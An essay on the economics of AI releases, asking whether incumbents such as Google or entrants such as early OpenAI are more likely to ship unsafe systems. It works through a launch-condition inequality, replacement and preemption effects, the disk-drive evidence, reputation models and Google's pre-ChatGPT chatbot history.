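# Are incumbent firms or entrants more likely to ship unsafe AI systems?

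## Market position and the decision to release an AI system

Companies that develop artificial intelligence mostly decide for themselves when to release a new system. Release may mean an app that anyone can open, paid access for other businesses, or a file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone can download and alter. A system released too early can do harm, from giving a customer bad advice to helping someone make a biological weapon. How much of that harm the company bears depends partly on what sort of company it is. An established firm usually has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does, which is a reason for caution. But it also has more to lose if the start-up gets to market first, which is a reason to hurry. It is therefore not obvious which sort of firm is more likely to ship something unsafe.

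Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the general problem as a market failure in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts. Many of the people an AI system may hurt are not the developer's customers, so the developer's costs do not include all of the harm to society. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may also lose market share to a less cautious one. Both problems apply to every developer, but whether they affect incumbents or entrants more depends on what each has to gain and lose.

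### Incumbents, entrants, leaders and followers

An incumbent is a firm that already earns profits in the market that a new product would enter or displace. An entrant has little or no existing profit there. Whether a firm is an incumbent or an entrant therefore depends on the market and the date.

Whether a company is an incumbent depends on the market. In 2023, Google was the incumbent in search but a latecomer in chatbots, where it released its first AI chatbot, Bard, to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT, as Fortune later reported. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the American court ruling on what to do about Google's search monopoly, Mehta (2025) found that no rival had taken search market share from Google. Mehta also recorded OpenAI's estimate that it held about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. Google's figures for March 2025 put ChatGPT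 at 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini at roughly 140 million.

The boundary between those markets also moved. Google's liability trial opened in September 2023 and the remedies hearing followed in May 2025, according to the Department of Justice (2025) chronology. Mehta noted that no witness at the trial testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the remedies hearing, however, put generative AI at the centre of the case.

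Whether OpenAI counts as an entrant or an incumbent depends on the date. It was founded in 2015 but had no consumer product until ChatGPT in November 2022, as CTV News reported, so at that launch it was an entrant in every consumer market it served. Less than four years later it had a billion active users, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave the figure as 1.2 billion a week. A start-up that releases a new kind of assistant now faces OpenAI as the incumbent.

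The definition depends on profits, which user numbers don't measure, but OpenAI also reported more than 50 million subscribers earlier in 2026 and an advertising trial with annualised revenue above $100 million. The relevant profit is the margin that a new product would reduce. A company can earn such a margin on its subscriptions and still lose money overall because of its spending on training and data centres.

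"Leader" and "follower" are separate terms from "incumbent" and "entrant", and refer to the firms ahead and behind in capability. The incumbent often isn't the leader, and an entrant with no customers may have the best model in the world. Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*, portrayed OpenAI as trying to catch up at the same event where it announced its 1.2 billion users.

### What the word "incumbent" bundles together

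People who call a firm an incumbent tend to mean several distinct things at once: existing profits, a reputation, a technical lead, assets it could use to pay for damage, and other product lines. Large technology companies often have most of these, but not all of them push a firm towards caution.

A firm may hesitate to launch a product that draws customers away from one it already sells (economists call this the replacement effect). But if a rival is about to launch the same product anyway, the firm's existing profits are at risk whatever it does, and they become a reason to launch sooner.

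An incumbent's other products can make a release both more valuable and riskier for the company. In 2025 Fortune judged that OpenAI might lead in model innovation while Google had the advantage in reach and distribution. Google can put a new model in front of people who already use search, which makes the model worth more to the company from the first day. But a bad failure would also happen in front of those people, under the brand Google uses to sell many other products.

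Incumbents more clearly have the advantage in assets, though the gap may be smaller than the word "start-up" suggests. Alphabet, Google's parent, had operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is more than the $30 billion OpenAI was planning to raise in an entire funding round, according to Palazzolo. But the round could value OpenAI at around $1.4 trillion, and a company valued that highly has a lot to lose in court.

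Google's hesitation over releasing a chatbot shows how hard it is to separate these properties in hindsight. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in 2025 that the company had a chatbot in-house before ChatGPT appeared and might have launched it a few months later. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports him saying that it was not yet at a level where people would have been "okay with Google putting out that product". This explanation depends on Google's reputation, since people might have accepted the same faults in a product from an unknown company.

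Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, put it more bluntly in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025): "we were too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things." But he also said that Google had underinvested in the technology and had not taken it very seriously. A firm that underrates a product will be slow to launch it whether or not it is safe. Both men were speaking years later and had good reason to credit the delay to caution rather than misjudgement, so we can't tell from their remarks how much each contributed. Neither mentioned the risk of losing search revenue, the motive an economist would look for first.

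### Who gets hurt

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A firm's decision to release a system depends more on who bears the harm and what they can do about it than on the cause.

When an AI system harms its users, it harms the firm's own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice to someone asking about a cancelled booking. A customer harmed by this advice can go elsewhere and tell others, and the agency loses business.

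Third-party harm falls on people who are not the firm's customers and so cannot punish it by leaving. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets someone create sexual images of a person without consent. The user may be satisfied with the product, while the victim has to rely on the courts, the press or a regulator. The outcome of a lawsuit is uncertain because such harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility for the product.

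Catastrophic harm is harm too large for any firm to pay for, such as a deliberately released pathogen that kills very large numbers of people. Most of its victims would be third parties, but it needs its own category because the penalties on a firm stop growing once it is bankrupt, while the harm can grow far larger. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so a finding that the market rewards firms for preventing toxic language or bad advice can't be extended to weapons.

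We can define a release as unsafe if the system's chance of causing serious harm is higher than the firm would accept if it had to pay for all the harm itself. Under this definition, a release can carry some risk without being unsafe.

### Two decisions

Deciding whether to release a system is separate from deciding how much safety work to do first. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies could not rule out, from their tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. These companies look bold for releasing the models but fairly careful for adding safeguards, so counting only who released and who held back would leave out their safety work.

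Safety work usually has diminishing returns. In Tsoy's model, a firm's costs per unit of output are a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with perfect training, n is the effective amount of safety-training data, b measures how sensitive costs are to safety work, and β measures how quickly the AI model learns from the data. If β were one half, a firm would need four times the data to halve the part of its costs that safety training can remove, and sixteen times the original amount to halve it again. The point at which a profit-seeking firm stops depends on its own losses from an accident, which may differ from the total losses to everyone.

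Tsoy's model has one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. In the basic version, only those firms suffer when something goes wrong. The provider gains from safety work only through the fees the firms are willing to pay, and it may invest too little because those fees do not return the full value of its effort. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profits. Competition can therefore raise spending on safety, at least for harms that hurt the firm selling the product.

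### The launch condition

A single inequality holds most of these considerations together. A firm that cares only about its own expected profit releases a system if

B − C + F > q[R + min(D, A)]

The left side is what the firm gains by releasing. B is the profit from the new product, C is the existing profit that the product displaces, and F is the loss from a rival going first, which the firm avoids by releasing now.

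The right side is the expected cost of a serious failure, which happens with probability q. If the system fails, the firm loses R, the future profit that depends on its reputation, and owes damages of D. It can't pay more than its available assets, A, so it actually pays the smaller of D and A. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are less than the damages it causes.

These quantities are all hard to observe, including C for Google. Mehta found in 2025 that chatbots had not yet cannibalised commercial queries, the searches people make when they want to buy something, and that Google's AI-written summaries had increased its US searches by 1.5 to 2%. This suggests C was small for some AI products and perhaps negative for the summaries. A year later search revenue was still growing, by 12%, but *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*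 (Huamani, 2026) quoted a portfolio manager on "a market worried about AI cannibalizing the franchise". Launch decisions depend on the C that executives expect, which may be wrong.

Dividing the left side by the bracket on the right gives the firm's risk tolerance threshold, the highest chance of failure at which it would still release:

(B − C + F) / [R + min(D, A)]

If C is larger than B and F together, the threshold is negative and the firm will not release even a perfectly safe product. A firm can therefore appear cautious when its decision not to release has nothing to do with safety.

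Technical lead, which is not a separate variable, affects the release decision mainly through F, since a firm far ahead of its rivals has less reason to fear being second, and through q if the firm spends the extra time on testing.

The inequality assumes that the firm keeps B even after a failure, though in practice a disaster might end the product. It also leaves out harm beyond D, so if a court would never award compensation for some injury, the firm ignores that injury except where it damages the firm's reputation.

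### A worked example

The numbers below are hypothetical and could be in billions of dollars. The incumbent appears twice, once with no rival close to launching and once with a rival close behind.

| | Incumbent, no rival near | Incumbent, rival near | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, profit from the new product | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| C, existing profit displaced | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| F, loss if a rival goes first | 0 | 5 | 1 |
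| R, future profit lost with reputation | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| D, damages owed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A, assets available to pay | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Risk tolerance threshold | 5.7% | 12.9% | 62.5% |

With no close rival, the incumbent gains 10 − 6 = 4 from release and stands to lose 40 + 30 = 70 if the system fails, so it tolerates a chance of failure up to 4/70, or 5.7%. A close rival adds 5 to the gain and raises the threshold to 9/70, or 12.9%. The entrant gains 4 + 1 = 5. It would owe the same damages of 30 but can pay only 5, and it has little reputation to lose, so its total loss is 8 and its threshold is 5/8, or 62.5%. This high threshold means that the prospect of failure does very little to deter the entrant, not that its product is likely to fail.

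The same bracketed term determines how much a firm would spend on safety work. Once the incumbent has decided to release, cutting the chance of failure by one percentage point saves it 0.70 on average, so it would pay up to that much for the improvement, while the entrant would pay up to 0.08. C, the displaced profit, drops out of this calculation because it can deter a firm from releasing but gives it no reason to test more carefully once it has decided to release. F matters again if testing takes long enough for a rival to release first.

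Relaxing the simplifications changes the thresholds but not their order. If a failure also wiped out B, the thresholds would fall to 5.0% and 11.3% for the incumbent and 41.7% for the entrant. If instead the full harm to other people were 100, of which the law recognised only 30, and each firm had to bear all of it, the incumbent with no nearby rival would release only up to a 2.9% risk of failure and the entrant up to 4.9%. As things stand, both would therefore make some unsafe releases, the incumbent over a narrow range of risks and the entrant over a very wide one.

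If the entrant has the same reputation and assets as the incumbent, which is plausible for an AI company that can raise tens of billions of dollars, its threshold drops from 62.5% to 5/70, or 7.1%. That is still above the 5.7% that the incumbent tolerates when no rival is near, but well below the 12.9% it tolerates with a rival close behind. In the second case, the incumbent is the more dangerous firm. Being new therefore matters less in this example than lacking money and reputation. Whether these orderings hold for real firms remains to be examined, one variable at a time.

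## Existing profits and the reluctance to launch

Economists have debated since the 1960s how much C, the existing profit that a new product displaces, discourages incumbents from innovating. They mostly studied research spending rather than product releases, but much of their reasoning also applies to releases.

### The replacement effect

In *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what a cost-cutting invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the increase over the profit it already earns with the old method, while the outsider has no old profit to lose and gains all of the new one.

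Suppose each unit of a service costs $60 to supply, and customers buy 100 − p units when the price is p dollars. A monopolist does best by charging $80, which sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $10 a unit, the best price becomes $55, which sells 45 units and earns $2,025. A newcomer would gain the full $2,025 from the invention, but the monopolist would gain only $1,625 because it was already earning $400.

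An invention like this is drastic, meaning that the new monopoly price ($55) is below the old cost ($60), so nobody using the old method can compete. Cutting the cost to $40 a unit is not drastic. A newcomer would like to charge $70, but others can still use the old method and sell at $60, so it charges $60, sells 40 units and earns $800. The monopolist has no such competitor, so it charges $70 and earns $900, but that is only $500 more than the $400 it earned before.

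Arrow proved that the outsider gains more than the monopolist from a cost cut of any size. The dollar difference between their gains grows with the size of the cut, until it equals the monopolist's entire old profit. The ratio between their gains is largest for very small cuts, which in this example are worth about twice as much to the outsider. Arrow concluded that "the preinvention monopoly power acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation."

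In both examples the monopolist's new profit is higher than its old one, so it would still launch if there were no risk. The old profit affects its decision when something might go wrong. If a serious failure would cost any firm $10,000, the monopolist with the smaller improvement would launch only if the chance of failure was below 500/10,000, or 5%, while the newcomer would accept up to 8%. If customers moved from a service full of profitable advertising to one that costs more to run and carries none, C could exceed B, and the monopolist would then not launch even a perfectly safe product.

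### When a rival could get there first

Arrow assumed that "only the monopoly itself can invent". By monopoly he meant a market that newcomers cannot enter. He wrote that a temporary monopoly open to new firms should count as closer to competition. Most technology companies are in this second position, with markets that new firms can enter.

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled a monopolist and a newcomer competing for a patent on the new technology, with the patent going to whoever spends more. As Gilbert (2006) explained in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a review of the theory and evidence, the monopolist has to share the market with the newcomer if it loses the patent. It therefore compares a monopolist's profit with the profit of one of two competing firms, rather than its new profit with its old one.

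In the example with a cost of $40, a monopolist that wins the patent earns $900. If it loses, it earns nothing because the newcomer can undercut it, so winning is worth $900. The newcomer would earn only $800 if it won, because it could not charge more than $60. The monopolist can therefore outbid the newcomer. The extra $100 is the efficiency effect, the difference between what a monopolist earns and what the two firms would earn in total after entry. For a drastic invention this difference disappears because the newcomer would be a monopolist if it won, and both firms value the patent at $2,025.

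The table shows the cases together, again with a loss of $10,000 from a serious failure. The two incumbent rows differ only in what a rival is expected to do.

| | Gain if cost falls to $40 | Risk tolerance threshold | Gain if cost falls to $10 | Risk tolerance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant | $800 | 8.0% | $2,025 | 20.3% |
| Incumbent, no rival can launch | $500 | 5.0% | $1,625 | 16.3% |
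| Incumbent, rival certain to launch if it doesn't | $900 | 9.0% | $2,025 | 20.3% |

Real rivals can rarely be certain whether they will succeed. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum replaced the bidding contest with a race in which spending raises a firm's chance of making the discovery but never guarantees it. The incumbent keeps earning its existing profit until someone succeeds, so it has less reason than the challenger to speed up the discovery. The challenger therefore invests more when the invention is drastic. A 1985 extension with many challengers and a series of inventions, each making the last obsolete, gave the same result.

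A simplified version of this reasoning fits into the launch condition. Let x be the chance that a rival will launch and destroy the incumbent's old profit if the incumbent waits. Then F, the loss from letting the rival go first, is x times C, and the incumbent's gain from launching becomes

B − C + xC = B − (1 − x)C

Existing profit discourages the incumbent from launching only to the extent that it expects to keep that profit by doing nothing. For the smaller invention, the incumbent's gain is $900 − (1 − x) × $400, which exceeds the entrant's $800 once x is above 75%. For the drastic invention, the incumbent's gain equals the entrant's only when x reaches 100%. In the previous section's example, where C was 6 and a nearby rival made F equal to 5, the incumbent was in effect assuming that x was about 83%.

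### Which effect is stronger

Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argued that the dispute between Arrow and Joseph Schumpeter is less deep than it looks. Schumpeter had argued in 1942 that large firms in concentrated markets do a great deal of the innovating. Shapiro's main principle, contestability, is that firms innovate when doing so lets them gain or protect profitable sales. A firm that will keep its customers anyway has weak incentives to innovate, but one that might lose them can be as strongly motivated to protect its sales as a newcomer is to win them.

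Whinston (2012), in a comment on "Competition and Innovation", distinguished Arrow's view from Schumpeter's by when competition occurs. Arrow was concerned with competition before the innovation, which encourages a firm to innovate by reducing the profits it earns if it doesn't. Schumpeter was concerned with competition afterwards, which reduces the reward for innovating. For an incumbent with a serious rival, the incentive to innovate depends on the profit it would earn next year if it did nothing, not on today's profits, which may be very high.

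It is doubtful that AI meets some of the conditions Gilbert lists for the preemption argument. The patent has to block every other way into the market, and the incumbent has to be a monopolist in the old technology. If there are many similar incumbents and the improvement is small, a newcomer can value the patent more than any of them does. The newcomer also has to be unable to sell the incumbent exclusive rights to the technology. Otherwise, the incumbent might buy the invention afterwards instead of racing for it.

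Launching a chatbot first doesn't keep rivals out of the market the way an all-embracing patent would. Google still released Bard after ChatGPT came out. This weakens the efficiency effect, because an incumbent can't keep a market to itself by launching early. But it doesn't restore the replacement effect. If a rival will launch whatever the incumbent does, the incumbent loses its old profit either way. That profit then has no bearing on its decision, and its incentives come to resemble an entrant's.

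Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* reaches a stronger conclusion for patent races that anyone can enter. If the incumbent can commit to its research spending in advance, the replacement effect disappears and the incumbent has more incentive to invest than any outsider. Outsiders keep joining until entry is no longer profitable, so the incumbent can't prolong its old profit by going slowly. This conclusion is probably too strong for the most capable AI models, since few companies can afford to train them, though many more can build products on top of them.

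The type of innovation also matters. Arrow's invention made an existing good cheaper, whereas ChatGPT was a new product. Gilbert points out that a monopolist can sell the old product alongside the new one and charge different customers for each, which a newcomer with only the new product can't do. In the market that *Product Innovation Incentives* studied, the two products are imperfect substitutes, and a monopolist selling both has more to gain from the new product than a newcomer competing against the old one if and only if the new product is of higher quality.

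Gilbert concluded that competition is more likely to favour innovation if firms already compete hard in the old product and the new product makes the old one obsolete. If Google can sell advertising next to both search results and AI-written answers, the new product does not make the old one obsolete, and Google's existing business becomes a reason to launch.

### Evidence from hard disk makers

Theory alone doesn't establish how large these effects are. The best measurement comes from hard disk drives, the industry Clayton Christensen used in 1997 to illustrate the "innovator's dilemma", in which successful firms fail to adopt the technology that replaces them. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that cannibalization (the displacement of a firm's existing sales) explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants.

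Igami's 2013 draft of the paper describes the data and method in detail, with slightly different estimates. The data come from an annual trade publication that followed the world's disk makers, 178 firms in all, from 1977 to 1999. Disks came in successively smaller diameters, and firms had to develop and build new assembly lines for each size. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to a new size, and those that did moved roughly two years after the entrants.

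Igami focused on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks between 1981 and 1998, because both were used in desktop computers and so competed directly. He first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, which determines how much of its old business an incumbent would lose. He then worked out production costs and the profits firms would earn with different numbers of competitors. Finally, he modelled each firm's yearly choice to stay, leave or adopt the new disk, and looked for the adoption costs that best explained what firms had done.

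To separate the motives, Igami removed them from the model one at a time. In the full model, the gap between the percentages of incumbents and entrants that had adopted the new disk averaged 10.32 percentage points over the first half of the period.

| Simulation in the 2013 draft | Gap in adoption, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full model | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization | 5.27 |
| No preemption | 16.45 |
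| No cost advantage for incumbents | 51.73 |

Igami removed cannibalization by splitting each incumbent into two independent businesses, one making old disks and the other free to develop new ones, which cut the gap roughly in half. He removed preemption by having firms ignore their own influence on what rivals would do, which widened the gap by 59%. Giving every firm the same adoption cost widened it fivefold, because incumbents had been paying much less than entrants (1.99 against 4.60 in the model's units).

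We therefore can't divide the gap into three shares that add up to 100%. Preemption and lower costs sped incumbents up, but cannibalization slowed them down enough that they still lagged. The timing of adoption also reflects preemption. In the model, the yearly chance that an incumbent would adopt rose to 37% as demand was about to take off in 1988, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new disks, so there was little left to preempt.

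The cost estimates are less reliable than the rest. Igami couldn't calculate standard errors for them, and the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry as well as innovating. A firm could recover about 4.00 of its 4.60 by selling up, so entrants may have been better at innovation itself.

Applying the result to AI also needs care. Disk makers broadly agreed on what the next disk would be, and the model assumed that they foresaw demand and costs perfectly. The firms also didn't have to consider whether a new disk would produce harmful output, such as defamation. The study is good evidence that existing profits can delay a launch by years even when rivals are arriving, but we can't infer from it how firms behave when the product itself may be dangerous.

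### Bolder products

Firms choose what to launch as well as when. In *The Novelty of Innovation*, Callander and Matouschek (2022) modelled a firm that decides how far to depart from existing products, with bigger departures making the outcome more uncertain. In their model, entrants choose more novel technologies than incumbents do, a version of Arrow's effect. Yet an entrant is less likely to fail in the market than an incumbent that innovates, and less likely to disrupt the incumbent than the incumbent is to disrupt itself.

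This seems contradictory because a more uncertain product should fail more often. One possible explanation is that an entrant can profit from being different. Its product may suit some people even if most would be better served by the incumbent's, and the more unusual it is, the less directly it competes. An incumbent already serves the market, so its new product has to increase its existing profits.

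For safety, the concern raised by the finding about boldness outweighs the reassurance from the finding about failure. The model counts only commercial failures, not harm to third parties, and a company has less experience to help it predict such harm when its design has fewer precedents. If novelty makes accidents harder to foresee, entrants will tend to release systems with a higher or less certain q, even when their businesses survive.

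Callander and Matouschek then allowed the incumbent to buy the entrant after it had innovated, and the result about boldness reversed. The prospect of a sale makes innovation more profitable, but the entrant now designs its product to be worth as much as possible to the buyer, which makes the product less novel. A start-up that hopes to be acquired by a large AI company might therefore take fewer technical risks than one that hopes to replace it. They conclude that a strict antitrust policy encourages bolder innovation, which anyone worried about untested AI systems might see as a drawback.

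### Google before ChatGPT

Google looks like a clear example of the replacement effect. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a more capable successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but offered neither to the general public. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to a few set tasks. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone three months later.

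Google's statements from the period point to safety, accuracy and reputation. In 2020 it said it was not releasing a demonstration of Meena because safety and bias were difficult to deal with. Its research paper on LaMDA, published in January 2022, reported that making the model larger improved the general quality of conversation more than it improved safety and factual accuracy. Safety and accuracy improved more when Google trained the model on human ratings and let it look things up.

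According to CNBC, employees at a Google staff meeting in December 2022 asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, replied that Google had more reputation at stake than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively, and that factual errors mattered especially in anything like search. Pichai and Brin gave a similar explanation years later, so they didn't invent it in hindsight, although by December 2022 Google already had a rival's success to explain away.

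None of these statements mentions lost search revenue. The omission is weak evidence that revenue didn't matter, because the Justice Department had been suing Google over its search monopoly since 2020. An executive who admitted to holding back a better product to protect search profits would have given the government evidence.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the Financial Times in February 2023 that profit from search was incremental for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of its search profit. According to the court in the Google case, Google handled about 90% of US search queries and Microsoft's Bing about 6%. Microsoft had assets comparable to Google's and had already been through a chatbot scandal in 2016, when it withdrew Tay within a day after users got it to post racist messages. The large difference between the two companies was in C, and Microsoft put a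 chatbot into its search engine while Google was still preparing Bard for the public.

This comparison supports the revenue explanation, but not conclusively. Microsoft also had more market share to win, and its partner, OpenAI, had already built the model. Microsoft had not released such a chatbot to the general public before ChatGPT either. Meta released one, BlenderBot 3, to the American public in August 2022. Meta had a famous brand to protect but no search business, which also fits the revenue explanation, though its brand arguably depended less on giving correct answers.

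Google changed course and announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Its models can't have become much more accurate by then, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the earlier restraint. Either the threat to search had become real, which raises x and cancels much of C, or ChatGPT's reception had shown that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which lowers R. *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes* (Callander, Lambert and Matouschek) describes firms as learning about opportunities from what has come before, and Google learned about its customers from ChatGPT without having to launch a chatbot first. Both changes happened at once, so the dates can't separate their effects.

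Concerns about reputation and accuracy are the better-documented reasons for Google's reluctance to launch. Search profits probably mattered too, perhaps more because they made waiting comfortable than because Google expected a chatbot to reduce them. Mehta found that no rival had taken search share from Google, so its sales were hardly contestable in Shapiro's sense. Brin's admission that the company had underinvested in the technology also fits this explanation. A firm in that position can delay a product without planning to suppress it, because it can give each doubt about it more weight than a company with nothing else to sell would.

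### Delay and safety work

The replacement effect is a theory about who launches new products, and any safety that results is a side effect. Google had a commercial reason to hesitate to launch a chatbot that might answer search queries. That reason would not apply to a tool for designing viruses, which would be far more dangerous but would not compete with search.

The delay also improves safety only if the firm spends the time on safety work. Google spent some of the time before ChatGPT's release on LaMDA's accuracy and safety, but a company could instead shelve its project and then rush to finish it when a rival appeared. It would then launch late with no more testing than an entrant had done.

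Once a product is on sale, C no longer matters, and reducing the product's errors resembles a cost-cutting invention that the firm uses on its own output. Gilbert found modest empirical support for the view that such improvements are worth more to large businesses, because the saving applies to everything they sell. If preventing an error saves one cent per user, the fix is worth $10 million to a company with a billion users and $100 to a start-up with ten thousand. A large incumbent therefore has a much stronger reason to make the fix, provided it bears the error's cost.

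## Reputation as a restraint on unsafe releases

A firm bears part of the harm from an error when its customers hear about it and leave. In the launch condition this loss is R, the future profit that depends on the firm's reputation. Fame alone doesn't determine R, so a famous company doesn't necessarily have a larger R than a start-up.

### Why a good name needs a profit margin

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to make a firm keep its promises if no court will enforce them. They assumed that managers care only about money.

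Suppose buyers can't judge a product until they have used it. The careful version costs c_H per unit to supply and the careless version costs c_L, which is less. A firm that sells the careful version at price p earns p − c_H on each unit, period after period. If it secretly supplies the careless version instead, it saves c_H − c_L. But buyers talk to one another, so in the next period they all leave for good, and the firm loses p − c_H in every later period. At a discount rate of r per period, that lost income is worth (p − c_H)/r today. The firm stays honest only if this is at least as much as it would save by cheating:

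p − c_H ≥ r(c_H − c_L)

Well-informed customers are therefore not enough. If competition pushes the price down to c_H, a firm has no profit to lose if its customers leave, so it cheats. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the careless version, and the careful one disappears from the market. To prevent this, the price has to stay permanently above c_H. Money a firm has sunk into its brand also helps, because the firm can't recover it by closing down.

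R is the lost income summed over all the firm's customers. A chatbot that everyone knew but that would never make money would have an R of zero. AI companies that lose money today have something to lose only because they expect profits later, though OpenAI's valuation suggests that its investors expect large ones.

### When failures are rare

Klein and Leffler had in mind qualities like the taste of a hamburger, which a buyer discovers at once. People may use an unsafe product for years without noticing anything wrong. Let d be the chance per period that buyers notice poor safety. Cheating for one period still saves c_H − c_L, but it now costs the firm its future profit only with probability d, so the condition becomes

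p − c_H ≥ (r/d)(c_H − c_L)

Shapiro (1980) derived an equivalent result in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working paper behind a well-known 1983 article. He gave safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase.

A chatbot subscription might cost $12 a month to supply with proper safety work and $10 without it. With a discount rate of 1% a month, a margin of two cents would deter the firm from skipping the safety work if customers noticed the difference immediately. If they had a 1 in 100 chance of noticing each month, the margin would have to be $2, and at 1 in 1,000 it would have to be $20. The price would then be $32 a month, which few people would pay for a service that looks the same as one costing $10 to run. A legal minimum standard that raised the cost of the careless version to $11 would halve the margin needed.

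Careful firms have accidents too, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the careless firm has a 1 in 100 chance each month of a failure that drives its customers away, and the careful firm a 1 in 200 chance. The margin needed rises from $2 to $6, because safety work now only halves the risk and the careful firm will probably lose its customers eventually anyway.

The firm's size also affects d. A fault that appears once in ten million queries would have appeared 120 times a day at ChatGPT's volume in March 2025. A start-up answering 10,000 queries a day would see it about once every three years. Klein and Leffler made a related point about word of mouth: a large firm gains less from cheating because a buyer's friends and family are more likely to be its customers too. An incumbent with many users therefore tends to have more to lose and a higher chance of losing it, which is a good theoretical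 reason to expect it to be more careful.

### Newcomers without a name

A newcomer has no record, so buyers have no reason to pay it a premium. Shapiro assumed that they would pay it only the price of the lowest-quality product. A careful newcomer therefore loses money on every sale until buyers recognise its quality, and it treats these losses as an investment in its reputation. In the subscription example, the start-up would charge $10 for a service that costs $12 to provide. If there were a 1 in 100 chance each month that buyers would notice its good safety record, it would have to do this for an average of 100 months before it could charge $14.

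Over its lifetime, the newcomer earns nothing from this strategy, because the later profits only just repay the early losses. It would also earn nothing by selling the careless version at cost. The theory therefore doesn't predict which a new firm will choose, and fairly small differences in its circumstances could decide it. A start-up with patient investors that hopes to sell to hospitals may be very careful, since its future depends on a reputation it is still building. A start-up with a year's cash left has no reputation to lose and can't wait 100 months for customers to notice that it is careful.

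Shapiro also noted that if newcomers could charge even slightly more than the careless version costs to make, they could sell it for one period, take the profit and leave. Excitement about a new AI product may create this opportunity, because people will pay for the novelty before anyone knows how safe it is.

Some related research also suggests that young firms are less careful. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, cites Douglas Diamond's work on borrowers, in which reputation gives those with short credit histories too little reason to behave well if there are enough bad borrowers in the market. The incentive improves as they build a good record. The model in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a study of eBay, implies that sellers with poor records are more likely to leave and may come back under a new identity. Klein and Leffler ruled this out by assumption. A small AI company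 would lose fairly little by changing its name, whereas Google would lose something very valuable.

### One brand on many products

Established companies often sell several products under one name. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, modelled customers who take a failure in one product as a sign that the firm will cut corners on all of them. A firm that lets the quality of one product slip therefore risks losing its profit from the others.

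Suppose a firm will be careful with its chatbot only if it stands to lose at least $20 a month in profit per customer, but customers will pay only enough to give it $5. A firm that sells nothing else will be careless. If each customer also brings in $15 a month of profit from the same firm's search engine, and would abandon both products after a chatbot failure, the firm has $20 a month at stake and will be careful. It doesn't have to give up any search profit, because the threat of losing it is enough.

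Rasmusen found that a firm can use its reputation for one product to vouch for the quality of another only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. A competitive firm's profit margin on its first product is only just large enough to deter it from lowering that product's quality, so the margin can't also deter it from lowering the quality of a second. Google's search business fits the description of a monopoly with more profit than this minimum, and most AI start-ups have no comparable business.

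The argument relies on customers connecting a failure in one product to the company's other products, and Rasmusen acknowledged that standard game theory doesn't single out the beliefs this requires. He cited one case in which customers seem to have made the connection. When a food brand with a large market share introduced a new product that failed, sales of the original fell. But someone who catches a company's chatbot inventing a quotation may still trust the company's maps. The company can also weaken the connection by launching a risky product under another name.

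### What competition does to the incentive

Klein and Leffler assumed that firms don't undercut the going price to win customers. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, dropped this assumption. Cheating saves a firm c_H − c_L whatever it charges today, and the profit it expects later keeps it honest. A firm can therefore cut today's price and still convince buyers that its product is good, because the customers it gains give it more future profit to protect. But its rivals can do the same, and if temporary price cuts win customers who stay, the margin that kept all the firms honest may disappear. Many AI companies give away a basic chatbot in the hope of winning such customers.

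Hörner reached a more favourable view of competition by allowing for the possibility that careful firms fail through bad luck. If a monopolist has served its customers well for years, they are convinced that it is good, so they put any failure down to chance and keep buying. The monopolist realises this and makes less effort. When customers can compare the firm with rivals, even a slightly worse opinion of it may make them switch. In the equilibrium Hörner studied, customers leave after a single bad experience, so only firms that have never had a failure stay in business. This gives every firm a strong reason to try hard, but it also drives out careful firms that were unlucky.

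*Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) models a firm that chooses its quality each period while its rivals always supply high quality. The firm compares the immediate gain from cheating on quality with the difference between its future profits with a good reputation and with a bad one. Additional rivals reduce the immediate gain and both future profits, so they can either strengthen or weaken the firm's incentive to supply high quality.

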